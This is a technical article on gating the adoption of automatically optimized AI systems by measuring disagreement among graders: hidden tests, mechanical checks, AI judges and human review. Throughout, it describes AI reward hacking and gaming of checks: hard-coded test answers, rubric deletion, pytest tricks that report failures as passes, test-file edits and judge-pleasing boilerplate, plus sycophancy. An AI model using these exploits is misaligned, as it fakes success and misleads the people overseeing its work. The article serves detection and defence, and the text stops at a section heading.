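# Using disagreement among graders to decide whether an optimized AI system is adopted, reviewed or blocked

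## Why disagreement among graders bears on adopting an optimized system

Developers often improve AI systems by automated search, in which a program proposes a changed version of a system, scores it, and keeps it if it scores better than the version in use. The score is only a proxy for the quality the developers want, so a version can raise the score without improving that quality. One defence is to score each version with several different graders and treat marked disagreement among them as a warning before adoption.

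*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from an early prototype that optimized an AI judge, a language model that reads a codebase and rates it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The judge's ratings differed from reference ratings of the same codebases by 0.96 points on average. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept whichever version scored best. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder string, so the judge returned prose that contained no ratings. The program that read its replies silently filled in a 3 for every quality. Those 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92 and the selection rule promoted the prompt without a rubric.

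Every component had worked as its developers specified. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the prompt, although the paper also counts the incident among its automatic rejections. Almost any second grader would have exposed the problem. A check on the share of replies that contained a rating would have shown a drop to zero. A check on ranking would have shown that the judge could not place a good codebase above a bad one, because it gave every codebase a 3. Either result would have conflicted with the improved error.

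### The parts of the decision

The *candidate* is the new version that the search proposes, which may be a model, a prompt, an agent or a whole pipeline. The *incumbent* is the system now in use, which the candidate would replace. The *optimizer* is the process, automated or human, that generates candidates and selects among them by score. A *grader* is anything that scores a candidate, including metrics, test suites, AI judges, people, and reward models (models trained to predict which outputs people prefer). The *optimized metric* is the grader whose score the optimizer tries to raise. A *held-out grader* is one whose scores the optimizer does not receive. An *exploit* is behaviour that raises a grader's score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. In Wahi's incident, the candidate was the rewritten prompt, the optimized metric was the average error, and the exploit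 was an unreadable reply that triggered a favourable default.

An *adoption gate* is the rule that turns the graders' verdicts into a decision to adopt the candidate, escalate it (suspend adoption until a person has reviewed it) or block it without waiting for a review. The gate can fail by stopping a sound candidate or by adopting one that relies on an exploit, and the two failures are seldom equally harmful.

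The gate applies to a whole system, but most published tests of graders concern single outputs, such as one answer or one pair of answers. Their findings do not always carry over to whole systems.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose an incumbent answers 70% of questions correctly and an optimizer produces four candidates, each exactly as good as the incumbent. If each candidate answers its own random sample of 100 questions, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. Some candidates will score higher than others by luck, and the optimizer keeps the highest scorer. The best of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to have gained 4.7 points even though it is no better than the incumbent. With sixteen candidates, the best draw is on average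 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the apparent gain is 8.1 points. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006).

Real candidates do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the proportion. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and *e* the standard deviation of the measurement noise particular to each candidate. Of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate, the real share is

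*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If scoring error varies as much as the candidates' real quality, half of the winner's lead is luck. If the candidates barely differ in quality, nearly all of the lead is luck. Hu and Tang let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored the rewrites on 16 test items. On other items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead.

Keeping only candidates that score above the incumbent makes measurement error a bigger problem when most proposals are bad, as they were in these runs. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the incumbent. A harmful candidate passes only when measurement error raises its score enough to hide the harm. If its true quality is one standard deviation of noise below the incumbent's, the error averages 1.53 standard deviations when it passes, and the change is logged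 as a gain.

Hu and Tang found large inflation in the scores of whole candidates. In their pre-registered runs, the final score of loops that selected on 16 items exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, showed a validation gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task when it selected on 16 items, but the real gain was 19.2. On grade-school mathematics, it showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the original. The models were small and the tasks had exact answers, so sampling luck is enough to explain these results without any exploit.

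Selection favours systematic errors in the same way. If a grader overrates long answers, candidates that give long answers will rank highest, and a larger test set won't correct this. A held-out grader helps because the optimizer did not select the winner for lucky scores or exploits on that grader. For the same reason, the optimized metric and a held-out grader will usually disagree somewhat about the winner even when it exploits nothing, so a gate that treated every such gap as evidence of an exploit would block nearly every candidate.

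### What a disagreement can mean

The most ordinary cause of disagreement is random noise in the graders. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same pair, and the two judges' majority verdicts matched on 76% of questions. Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs, so the judges look less consistent than they would on easier ones. Much of this noise cancels when many verdicts are combined to assess a candidate. At that flip rate, a candidate's win rate over 500 independent comparisons would vary between reruns with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points. The candidate's own behaviour adds noise too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the same agent's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.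 The remedy for noise is more runs, and once those are done, noise is no reason to hold a candidate back.

However, reruns do not remove all of the difference between judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the spread in scores among three AI judges on the same outputs was two to four times the spread in one judge's scores across ten reruns. Some of that spread exists because some judges score more harshly than others. One judge gave an average of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source text, while another gave 0.823. A constant offset of this kind affects the incumbent system as much as the candidate.

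Graders also disagree when the task is ambiguous. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes how six graders, three of them human, marked one answer from a Thai bar exam. All six agreed on which legal citation was missing, but they disagreed about which band of the marking scheme the answer belonged in, because the regulations don't specify the band for an answer with that gap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among human annotators, attributes such disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators. In the bar exam case the cause was the task, and the people who own the rubric should fix it. The disagreement is a reason to doubt the candidate system only if the system's gains are concentrated in the ambiguous cases.

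When graders disagree, a conflict between goals can look like an exploit of one grader. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of such a conflict in a whole system, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals, then found that the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. It began a rollback three days after completing the launch. The graders differed partly because they measured different things, and a developer may want both users' approval and sound advice. One could equally call the flattery an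 exploit of the approval signal. Which description fits depends on whether approval counts as a goal or as a proxy for one. A person has to decide that, and averaging the graders' scores would hide the question.

Sometimes one grader is wrong. In a contract-review loop that Wahi ran, a faulty import program marked clauses as compliant whenever a certain text string was missing, even where the human reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly flagged an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge relied on the corrupted label and counted this as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A grader that used the reviewers' comments would have disagreed with the judge. A mistake like this calls for repairing the faulty grader and scoring again, because until then its verdict is not evidence for or against the candidate.

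The gate exists to catch exploits that work on only some graders. Another of Wahi's optimizers wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of terms that one AI judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed this judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the other scores, including the agent's precision in finding defects, did not change.

Scores that move apart over time are a still clearer sign. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a model during training with two judges, the one that supplies the reward and a stronger one from a different model family. A fixed bias in either judge can explain a constant gap between their scores, but not one score rising while the other falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rise in the proxy score alongside a fall in independently assessed performance as its working signal of over-optimization. It adds that an exploit can be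 present from the start or leave true quality flat, as Wahi's boilerplate did, so the absence of a fall is only weak evidence that there is no exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its reference panel of three frontier models the same prompts and rubrics as the training judge, so different instructions cannot explain a gap between their scores. All three papers compare averages over many responses, which makes them more relevant to the adoption decision than tests on single answers.

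Agreement among graders doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share an error. On 23 mostly difficult agent runs where the two AI judges in *BAITBENCH* (2026) agreed about cheating, human annotators agreed with them on 18.

### Missing knowledge and unclear cases

These causes reflect an older distinction between *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so further information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself and remains however much one learns. Sending a case to a reviewer therefore helps when the uncertainty is epistemic but wastes the reviewer's time when it is aleatoric.

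A common formula separates them. Ten graders each give a probability that the candidate is better than the incumbent. In one situation all ten give 50%. In another, five give 100% and five give 0%. The average is 50% both times, so the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is one bit both times. The formula splits that total:

entropy of the average = average of the individual entropies + disagreement.

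When all ten graders are undecided, the average of their individual entropies accounts for the full one bit of total uncertainty, and disagreement is zero. When they are certain but evenly split, their individual entropies are zero and disagreement accounts for the full bit. The average entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

That reading assumes that the graders are all estimating a single fact, which is often not the case. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) starts from a pool of human experts who may legitimately differ. It treats a confident split among the experts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the AI judge's ignorance of how the pool divides as epistemic uncertainty. Graders who split over whether a candidate reads cached answers are missing information about a matter of fact, but the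 question of whether its tone is warm enough may have no single answer.

Lail tested the distinction between a judge's epistemic uncertainty and its total uncertainty on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Sending experts the tenth of items with the highest epistemic uncertainty reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the tenth with the highest total uncertainty. Sending the items with the fewest labels so far reduced error by 14.3 units, so the result supports choosing items by epistemic uncertainty more than it supports Lail's way of estimating it. The result also applies only to individual items.

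Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the two kinds can be told apart in practice. Published definitions contradict each other, and in experiments they review, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They also point out that a clarifying question can make an unclear case solvable, much as a better marking scheme would have done for the bar exam.

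The useful question for a gate is which further observation would settle the matter. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty survives any amount of the usual data but disappears with one observation of a different kind. Wahi's placeholder prompt is a good example. Rerunning the evaluation a thousand times would have confirmed the error of 0.92, but reading one reply would have shown that it contained no rating.

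The methods for building such a gate come from selective prediction, uncertainty estimation and anomaly detection. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes selective prediction, which lets a model withhold a decision when it is likely to be wrong and pass the case to a human expert or a stronger model. Uncertainty estimation estimates how likely an error is, often from how much several models disagree. Anomaly detection finds cases unlike those seen before. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a related method, novelty rejection, in which a classifier abstains on inputs far from its training data. All three fields developed around single inputs, but an adoption gate has to apply their methods to a system that will produce many thousands of outputs.

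## Choosing graders that would not all fail together

Graders can disagree about an exploit only if at least one of them relies on evidence that the exploit does not affect. Graders that rely on the same evidence tend to make *shared errors*, mistakes that every grader makes on the same output or candidate, and these produce no disagreement. Choosing graders therefore starts with what each one can observe.

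### What each kind of grader can expose

Hidden tests expose a candidate that fits the visible tests without doing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, each with two test suites. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features but require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that meets the specification should pass both suites. In one run on a C compiler task, the search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced, and selected, a program that looked up each test's stored answer in a 2,900-line table. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Each candidate was a complete program, so this evidence concerns whole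 candidates.

A candidate can score lower on the hidden suite than on the visible one without cheating. Many of the SQL databases in the same study handled each command separately and failed when a query combined several. One passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found such failures far more often than deliberate exploits. Neither kind of program should replace a working incumbent, so the gate can stop both before anyone knows the cause.

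Mechanical checks apply fixed rules to files and formats, so persuasive wording has no effect on them. They also cost little to run. In Wahi's later pipeline, four such checks ran on every proposed prompt before an AI judge read it. Two limited the number of edits and added examples, another searched for instructions to read files or run commands, and the last confirmed that the prompt still parsed and specified the agreed output format. A rejection stood even if the AI judge approved the change. Over about fifty iterations, the pipeline's automatic gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered a pass rate, three contained instructions to read files or run commands, two added too many examples, one was the placeholder prompt, and one passed a canary case, a test that no honest system can pass.

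Fixed rules also reject sound work in an unexpected form. One of Wahi's scoring scripts crashed on correct answers because they arrived as a list. Finer rules can reduce this problem. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, compares the parsed structure of the test file before and after the agent's work. This distinguishes formatting changes, edits that leave the tests as strict as before, and edits that weaken them, whereas a rule that flags any change would treat all three alike.

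AI judges can assess qualities that no fixed rule captures, but their accuracy depends on the information they have. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test of an AI judge on 40 transcripts of agent runs, some with exploits and some without. The judge saw the task description, the transcript and the official result. It was right 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The judge could see what the agent tried, but it lacked the grader's source code, which shows whether the attempt could affect the score, and the scoring record, which shows whether it did.

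A judge can detect more exploits when it compares transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses 517 human-verified transcripts that cover 54 types of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the exploits when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several. A gate could show the judge the candidate's runs beside the incumbent's on the same tasks, although the study did not test that arrangement. Both studies concern single runs, and newer judges may do better.

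A judge with a trusted reference has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether the output fits the evidence. Such a reference is an *anchor*, meaning outside evidence of true quality that developers can use to check the graders. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) altered a number or a name in true statements and tested whether three small language models would accept the resulting false claims, with and without references. Without references, the judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with false numbers and 3.1% of those with false names. With references, they unanimously accepted none. These figures cover only claims that a stronger model had correctly rejected, so they leave out the hardest cases. On 190 false scientific claims, unanimous acceptances fell from ten to zero when the judges could read the published abstract.

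References have limits too. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search method to find references for the scientific claims, the panel still accepted few false claims, but it accepted only about 30% of true ones, down from 59.5%. On claims that contradicted themselves, references raised false acceptances from 1.3% to 13.8%. An outside source is little help when the error lies in the claim's own logic. All of this evidence concerns single claims.

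People can catch the error when an AI judge detects a defect but misjudges how serious it is. Wahi's AI judge scored a service that never released its memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert scored it 1. The judge also praised a library's error handling as defensive when the library silently discarded every error. Human review is slow, so most teams reserve it for disputed cases and for labelling the cases used to test the other graders. A model may have written some of those labels. In Wahi's code benchmark, engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the rest.

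### Why one grader must stay hidden

If the optimizer receives every grader's scores, it will favour candidates that exploit the whole panel at once, and the panel's agreement will then be weak evidence of quality.

More thorough visible tests do not remove this problem. Zhao and colleagues let agents see additional tests that combined features. On the SQL task, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

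Wahi split each larger test suite once, before the first iteration. The models that wrote and reviewed changes saw only the training cases, and the hidden cases produced only a pass rate, with no details of the failures. On the largest suite, one optimization pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, which is reasonable evidence of a real gain. Most of the other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, so one case moves the pass rate by 12 to 25 points and these sets can reveal only gross failures.

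### Three detectors on the same solutions

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three automated detectors using *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in 2025, and checked the flagged cases by hand. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder that also held the visible test cases and the testing script, so an agent could copy the answers or edit the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous, with tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

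The detectors used different evidence:

- Holdout tests were 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, which the agent could not see. This detector flagged any solution that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one.
- Edit detection flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.
- An AI judge read the problem and the final code, then classed the solution as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a shortcut that works on many inputs but does not solve the general problem.

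For three commercial agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI), the holdout tests flagged 14 solutions. Seven were exploits, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate programs that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The holdout tests missed three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, that passed every visible and holdout test because the test cases covered the problem poorly. Some solutions with hard-coded answers were also missed because they failed the visible tests too, and the rule considered only solutions that passed those.

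Most of the edits found by edit detection were cleanup. In several runs, Gemini deleted the testing script after its solution had passed. In one other run, it removed the script's time limit, which the researchers counted as an exploit even though the submitted program was correct under the original script.

The AI judge was the most useful of the three. On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed no known exploit and wrongly flagged one solution by Codex or Claude Code, because the code contained an adjustable parameter. On the ambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two exploits. Both missed exploits were in solutions to a problem with an incorrect test case, and the judge had not seen the test cases. These 308 solutions included only 12 confirmed exploits, too few to rank the better judges with any confidence. Contest programs also suit a judge because they are short and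 the final code usually contains the whole exploit. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases, which fits the poor result in *BenchShield*.

A human reviewer settled 27 cases. These were every solution that any of five AI judges or either of the other detectors had flagged, plus solutions that GPT-5 called heuristic but that passed every test. The reviewer cleared the slow programs and classed Gemini's deletions as undesirable behaviour that did not help its score. The researchers only spot-checked solutions that no detector had flagged. An exploit that every detector missed would therefore count as honest work, so the study measures wrong flags well but gives only a lower bound on misses.

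These verdicts are on single solutions, but a decision to adopt a system should depend more on how often it submits heuristics overall. On the clear problems, Claude Code submitted them 20.7% of the time, Codex 0.7% and Gemini never.

### When a lenient and a strict evaluator disagree

Some pairs of graders differ mainly in how easily a candidate can tamper with them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used such a pair to study how exploits spread between coding agents that share their work. The lenient evaluator ran pytest, a Python testing tool that runs files the agent supplies. This allowed three known exploits: an agent could end the test process early with a success code, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes. The strict evaluator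 blocked all three by calling the submitted function in a separate process on the same inputs and comparing the results as text.

The study counts a submission as a confirmed exploit only if three conditions hold together:

1. The code contains one of the known mechanisms.
2. The lenient evaluator passes the submission.
3. The strict evaluator fails it.

The split verdict alone does not prove cheating, because the strict evaluator can fail a submission for other reasons. For example, a correct program might return its answer in a form that the text comparison rejects. Finding the mechanism is not proof either, because the suspicious code may never run, or the program may be correct without it. When all three conditions hold, the submission has failed and the failure has a likely cause.

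Hu and colleagues inspected 400 randomly chosen submissions that met the criterion, and all 400 were exploits. The criterion therefore produces few false positives, but this check doesn't measure how many exploits it misses. It does miss hard-coded test answers, which some of the trained models produced. Hard-coding uses none of the listed mechanisms, and it passes both evaluators because they use the same inputs. Hidden tests with new inputs could catch it. A split verdict without a known mechanism may also be a new exploit, so the candidate still needs a closer look.

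The optimizer in this study never saw the strict evaluator's verdict, which was used only for auditing. Each grader in a panel should also reach its verdict before it sees any other grader's. When Hu and colleagues told AI reviewers that the lenient evaluator had passed a submission, most of the reviewers accepted more exploits.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to be wrong about the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to label 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, each item is a pair of sentences, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

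For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every wrong label and a 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between the records of each pair of judges. On the main dataset the mean correlation was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes. Suppose that *k* votes each have variance *v* and that every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v* / *n*. The two are equal when

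*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 / *r*, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would supply fewer than three. Panels of five already had 1.96 on average, and four more judges added only 0.22. Reducing the correlation helps far more than adding judges. Three graders with a correlation of 0.1 would supply 2.5 effective votes, more than all nine of Kohli's judges.

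Unanimity was weaker evidence than it would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main dataset and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would have been right on more than 99.9%. The panel scored 72.0% on this dataset, and its best member scored 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying that judge requires the correct labels.

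Judges from different companies did not reliably make different errors. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effective number of independent votes fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, and to 1.94 when Kohli asked all nine judges to reason step by step. Human panels did better, and Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

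Some items are hard for everyone, which could make errors coincide even if the judges had nothing else in common. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed about them. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty of that kind explains little of it. The majority label may also not be the only defensible answer. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 judges with the full spread of human labels on the same three tasks. The count depends on what the panel is for, but it was small on both measures: between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's measure, and between 2.3 and 3.75 human labels by how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion.

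The correlation between graders' errors also predicts how accurate a panel will be. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicts the accuracy of juries of similar judges on two datasets. Predictions that assumed the judges erred independently were off by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 points. Those that allowed for correlated errors were off by 0.8 and 0.4.

All of these figures come from single items, and the panel could do worse when judging a whole candidate. If the candidate exploits a preference all the judges share, such as favoring long answers, the panel could be worth little more than one vote, even if its errors on ordinary items look fairly independent. Ensembles of reward models can share preferences in the same way.

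### Building the panel

The graders on the panel should use different sources of evidence. For a coding agent, the panel might consist of hidden tests, a check for weakened test files, an AI judge that sees the final code along with the tests and the scoring record, and a person who reviews the cases the others flag. A lookup table would pass the file check but fail the hidden tests, and tampering with the test report would not change the code the judge reads. The developers then decide which of these graders the optimizer will never see.

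The next step is to run every grader on labelled cases and measure how often their errors coincide. Kohli's estimate stabilized at 200 to 300 labelled items. The set should include known exploits, since graders that err independently on ordinary outputs may still miss the same exploit. Zhou and Lin calculated the correlation on false claims only, and found 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. They also compared the rate of unanimous misses with the rate expected if errors were independent. For example, if three judges each missed 20% of exploits independently, 0.8% would get past all three. A measured rate of 5% would mean the judges fail together about six times as often as independent judges would.

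Past candidates with known exploits are the most relevant labelled cases for a gate, but most teams will have only a few, so a correlation between graders computed from them is too noisy to use. A table of which grader caught which exploit is more informative, and an exploit that no grader caught shows what kind of evidence the panel lacks.

Developers can then remove one judge at a time and see what changes. In Kohli's panel, accuracy rose after six of the nine possible removals, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Replacing judges can also help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped one or two for less accurate judges that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of the variety in the panel's errors rose by 25 to 56%. The search covered thousands of possible panels, so a team that copies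 it should confirm such small accuracy gains on new cases.

Smaller panels are also easier to check. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each added judge changes the set of joint verdicts that developers must estimate from human labels. Three judges that answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of verdicts, but nine can produce 512, too many for a few hundred labelled cases to cover.

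This pruning suits judges that answer the same question from the same evidence. A mechanical check can pass every candidate for months and still be the only grader that would catch a deleted rubric, so developers should keep it as long as that exploit is possible.

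## Measuring disagreement

The raw scores from a mixed panel are hard to compare. One grader may mark out of 5, another may report a pass rate, and a third may simply be harsh. Developers can turn them into a *disagreement score*, which measures how far the graders' verdicts on one candidate differ, in four steps:

1. Put the graders on a common scale, using data kept apart from the search.
2. For each grader and each item, subtract the incumbent's score from the candidate's.
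3. Measure how far the graders differ on each item.
4. Summarize the item-level results for the whole candidate.

### A common scale

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale each grader's scores by subtracting an offset and dividing by a scale factor. Both numbers come from a calibration set that is not used in search, training or final evaluation. A convenient unit for an adoption gate is the *incumbent standard deviation*, the standard deviation of one grader's scores for the incumbent across the calibration items. If an AI judge's incumbent standard deviation is 0.5 points, a rise from 3.5 to 4.5 is a gain of 2.0 units.

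The data must be separate because tuning can fit a grader too closely to a small set. Wahi tuned a code judge on 15 directories until its scores exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54, the same judge matched only 51.9%. Labels supplied by a model may explain some of that drop, but the calibration was clearly worse than it had looked. Reusing the optimizer's own cases will also make the unit too small if earlier rounds of search fitted the incumbent to them, because its scores on those cases will be unusually high and even.

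Dividing by a standard deviation assumes that equal steps in score mean equal steps in quality. When they don't, Afrin and Shihab advise learning a mapping from each grader's scores to a common target, for example with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. They warn that converting scores to ranks is not enough to make them safe to add together.

Pass/fail checks also fit badly on this scale. If the incumbent passes a check on 99% of items, the standard deviation is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.1, so a single failure counts as a drop of about ten units. Such checks are better left as votes.

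### Removing differences in strictness

Subtracting each judge's score for the incumbent from its score for the candidate corrects two errors that differences in strictness cause when raw scores are compared. The first is apparent disagreement where there is none. Suppose a lenient judge scores the incumbent 4.5 and the candidate 4.7, while a strict judge scores them 3.5 and 3.7. Their raw scores for the candidate differ by a full point, but both judges rate it 0.2 points above the incumbent. The second error is hidden disagreement. If a strict optimized metric rises from 3.5 to 4.5 while a lenient held-out judge stays at 4.5, both give the candidate 4.5, but only the optimized metric improved.

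The subtraction should be done separately for each prompt. Afrin and Shihab show that expected disagreement has two parts, one from the graders' varying errors and one from constant offsets on each prompt. They also show that applying the same rescaling to all of a grader's scores may not remove the offsets. For example, a grader might be harsh only on legal prompts, and subtracting on each prompt removes that harshness too.

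The correction has two drawbacks. The difference between two independent, equally noisy scores has twice the variance of either score, so the gate needs more items or more repeated gradings. Subtraction also cancels the effect of any exploit that the incumbent uses to the same extent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends reporting the two original scores alongside any gap between them, which at least lets reviewers look for such an exploit.

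### Four measures of disagreement

The right measure depends on the kind of score the graders give.

| Measure | Calculation | Suitable scores |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across graders | Average squared distance from the panel's mean | Numerical scores on a common scale |
| Vote entropy | −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of graders giving each verdict | Pass/fail verdicts or other categories |
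| Signed gap | Optimized metric minus the mean of the held-out graders | Numerical scores or pass rates on a common scale |
| Ranking difference | Change in the candidate's place, or the rank correlation between graders | Scores that give a reliable order but unequal steps |

Suppose candidate A differs from the incumbent by +2.0 incumbent standard deviations on the optimized metric and by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3 on three held-out graders. The mean of these four differences is 0.5. Their squared distances from the mean are 2.25, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.64, which average to a variance of 0.785. The held-out differences average zero, so the signed gap is 2.0. The gain is large on the optimized metric but, on average, absent on the other graders.

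Suppose candidate B receives the same four scores, but the optimized metric gives +0.2 and a held-out grader gives +2.0. The variance is still 0.785, because the formula ignores which grader gave which score. The signed gap is −0.4, so there is no sign that candidate B exploits the optimized metric. The developers should instead check the held-out grader for a fault, or look for an improvement that only this grader measures.

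The two measures are related. In a panel of *k* graders with one optimized metric,

variance = (*k* − 1)/*k*² × gap² + (*k* − 1)/*k* × variance among the held-out graders.

For candidate A, the gap contributes 0.750 to the variance and the held-out graders contribute 0.035. For candidate B, the gap contributes 0.030 and the held-out graders contribute 0.755. A gap of 2.0 adds 0.75 to the variance of a four-grader panel but only 0.36 to that of a ten-grader panel. Adding held-out graders therefore reduces a lone outlier's effect on the variance, but it usually makes the signed gap more precise.

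The signed gap is therefore more direct evidence of an exploit than variance is. Optimization pushes the optimized metric upward, so an exploit should leave it above the held-out graders, which the optimizer never saw. Variance rises just as much when a held-out grader is faulty, an item is ambiguous or the optimized metric gives an unusually low score. Using the signed gap requires developers to know which scores reached the optimizer. If several did, their average can replace the single optimized metric. A positive gap doesn't prove an exploit, because selection or an unintentional bug can also produce one.

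Vote entropy comes from query by committee, a method described in *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) in which several models vote on unlabelled items and people label those that split the vote. With four graders, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of zero, a 3–1 split has 0.81 bits and a 2–2 split has one bit. Variance ranks pass/fail splits in the same order, so entropy is mainly useful when there are three or more possible verdicts. If the graders give probabilities instead of votes, their disagreement can be measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each grader's distribution from the panel's average. This equals the disagreement term in the entropy formula given earlier.

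Like variance, vote entropy shows how much graders disagree but not which of them passed the item. A 3–1 split gives 0.81 bits whether the optimized metric is the only grader to pass an item or the only one to fail it. *Rubric Dropout* avoids this problem with a one-sided count, the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and the stronger judge rejects. The choice of denominator also affects the result. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating by coding models, divides confirmed exploits by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise seem perfectly honest.

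When the optimizer produces several candidates, disagreement can be measured by comparing how graders rank them. The winner among eight candidates, for example, might rank first on the optimized metric and sixth on a held-out grader. A grader's strictness and scoring scale don't affect this comparison, but ranks exaggerate trivial differences between nearly equal candidates. Some drop in rank is also normal when the search picked the winner partly by luck. Graders can also rank candidates differently when no candidate exploits a grader. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families using rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A ranking difference is therefore stronger evidence of an exploit on tasks with a clear right answer.

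### What the signed gap shows in whole models

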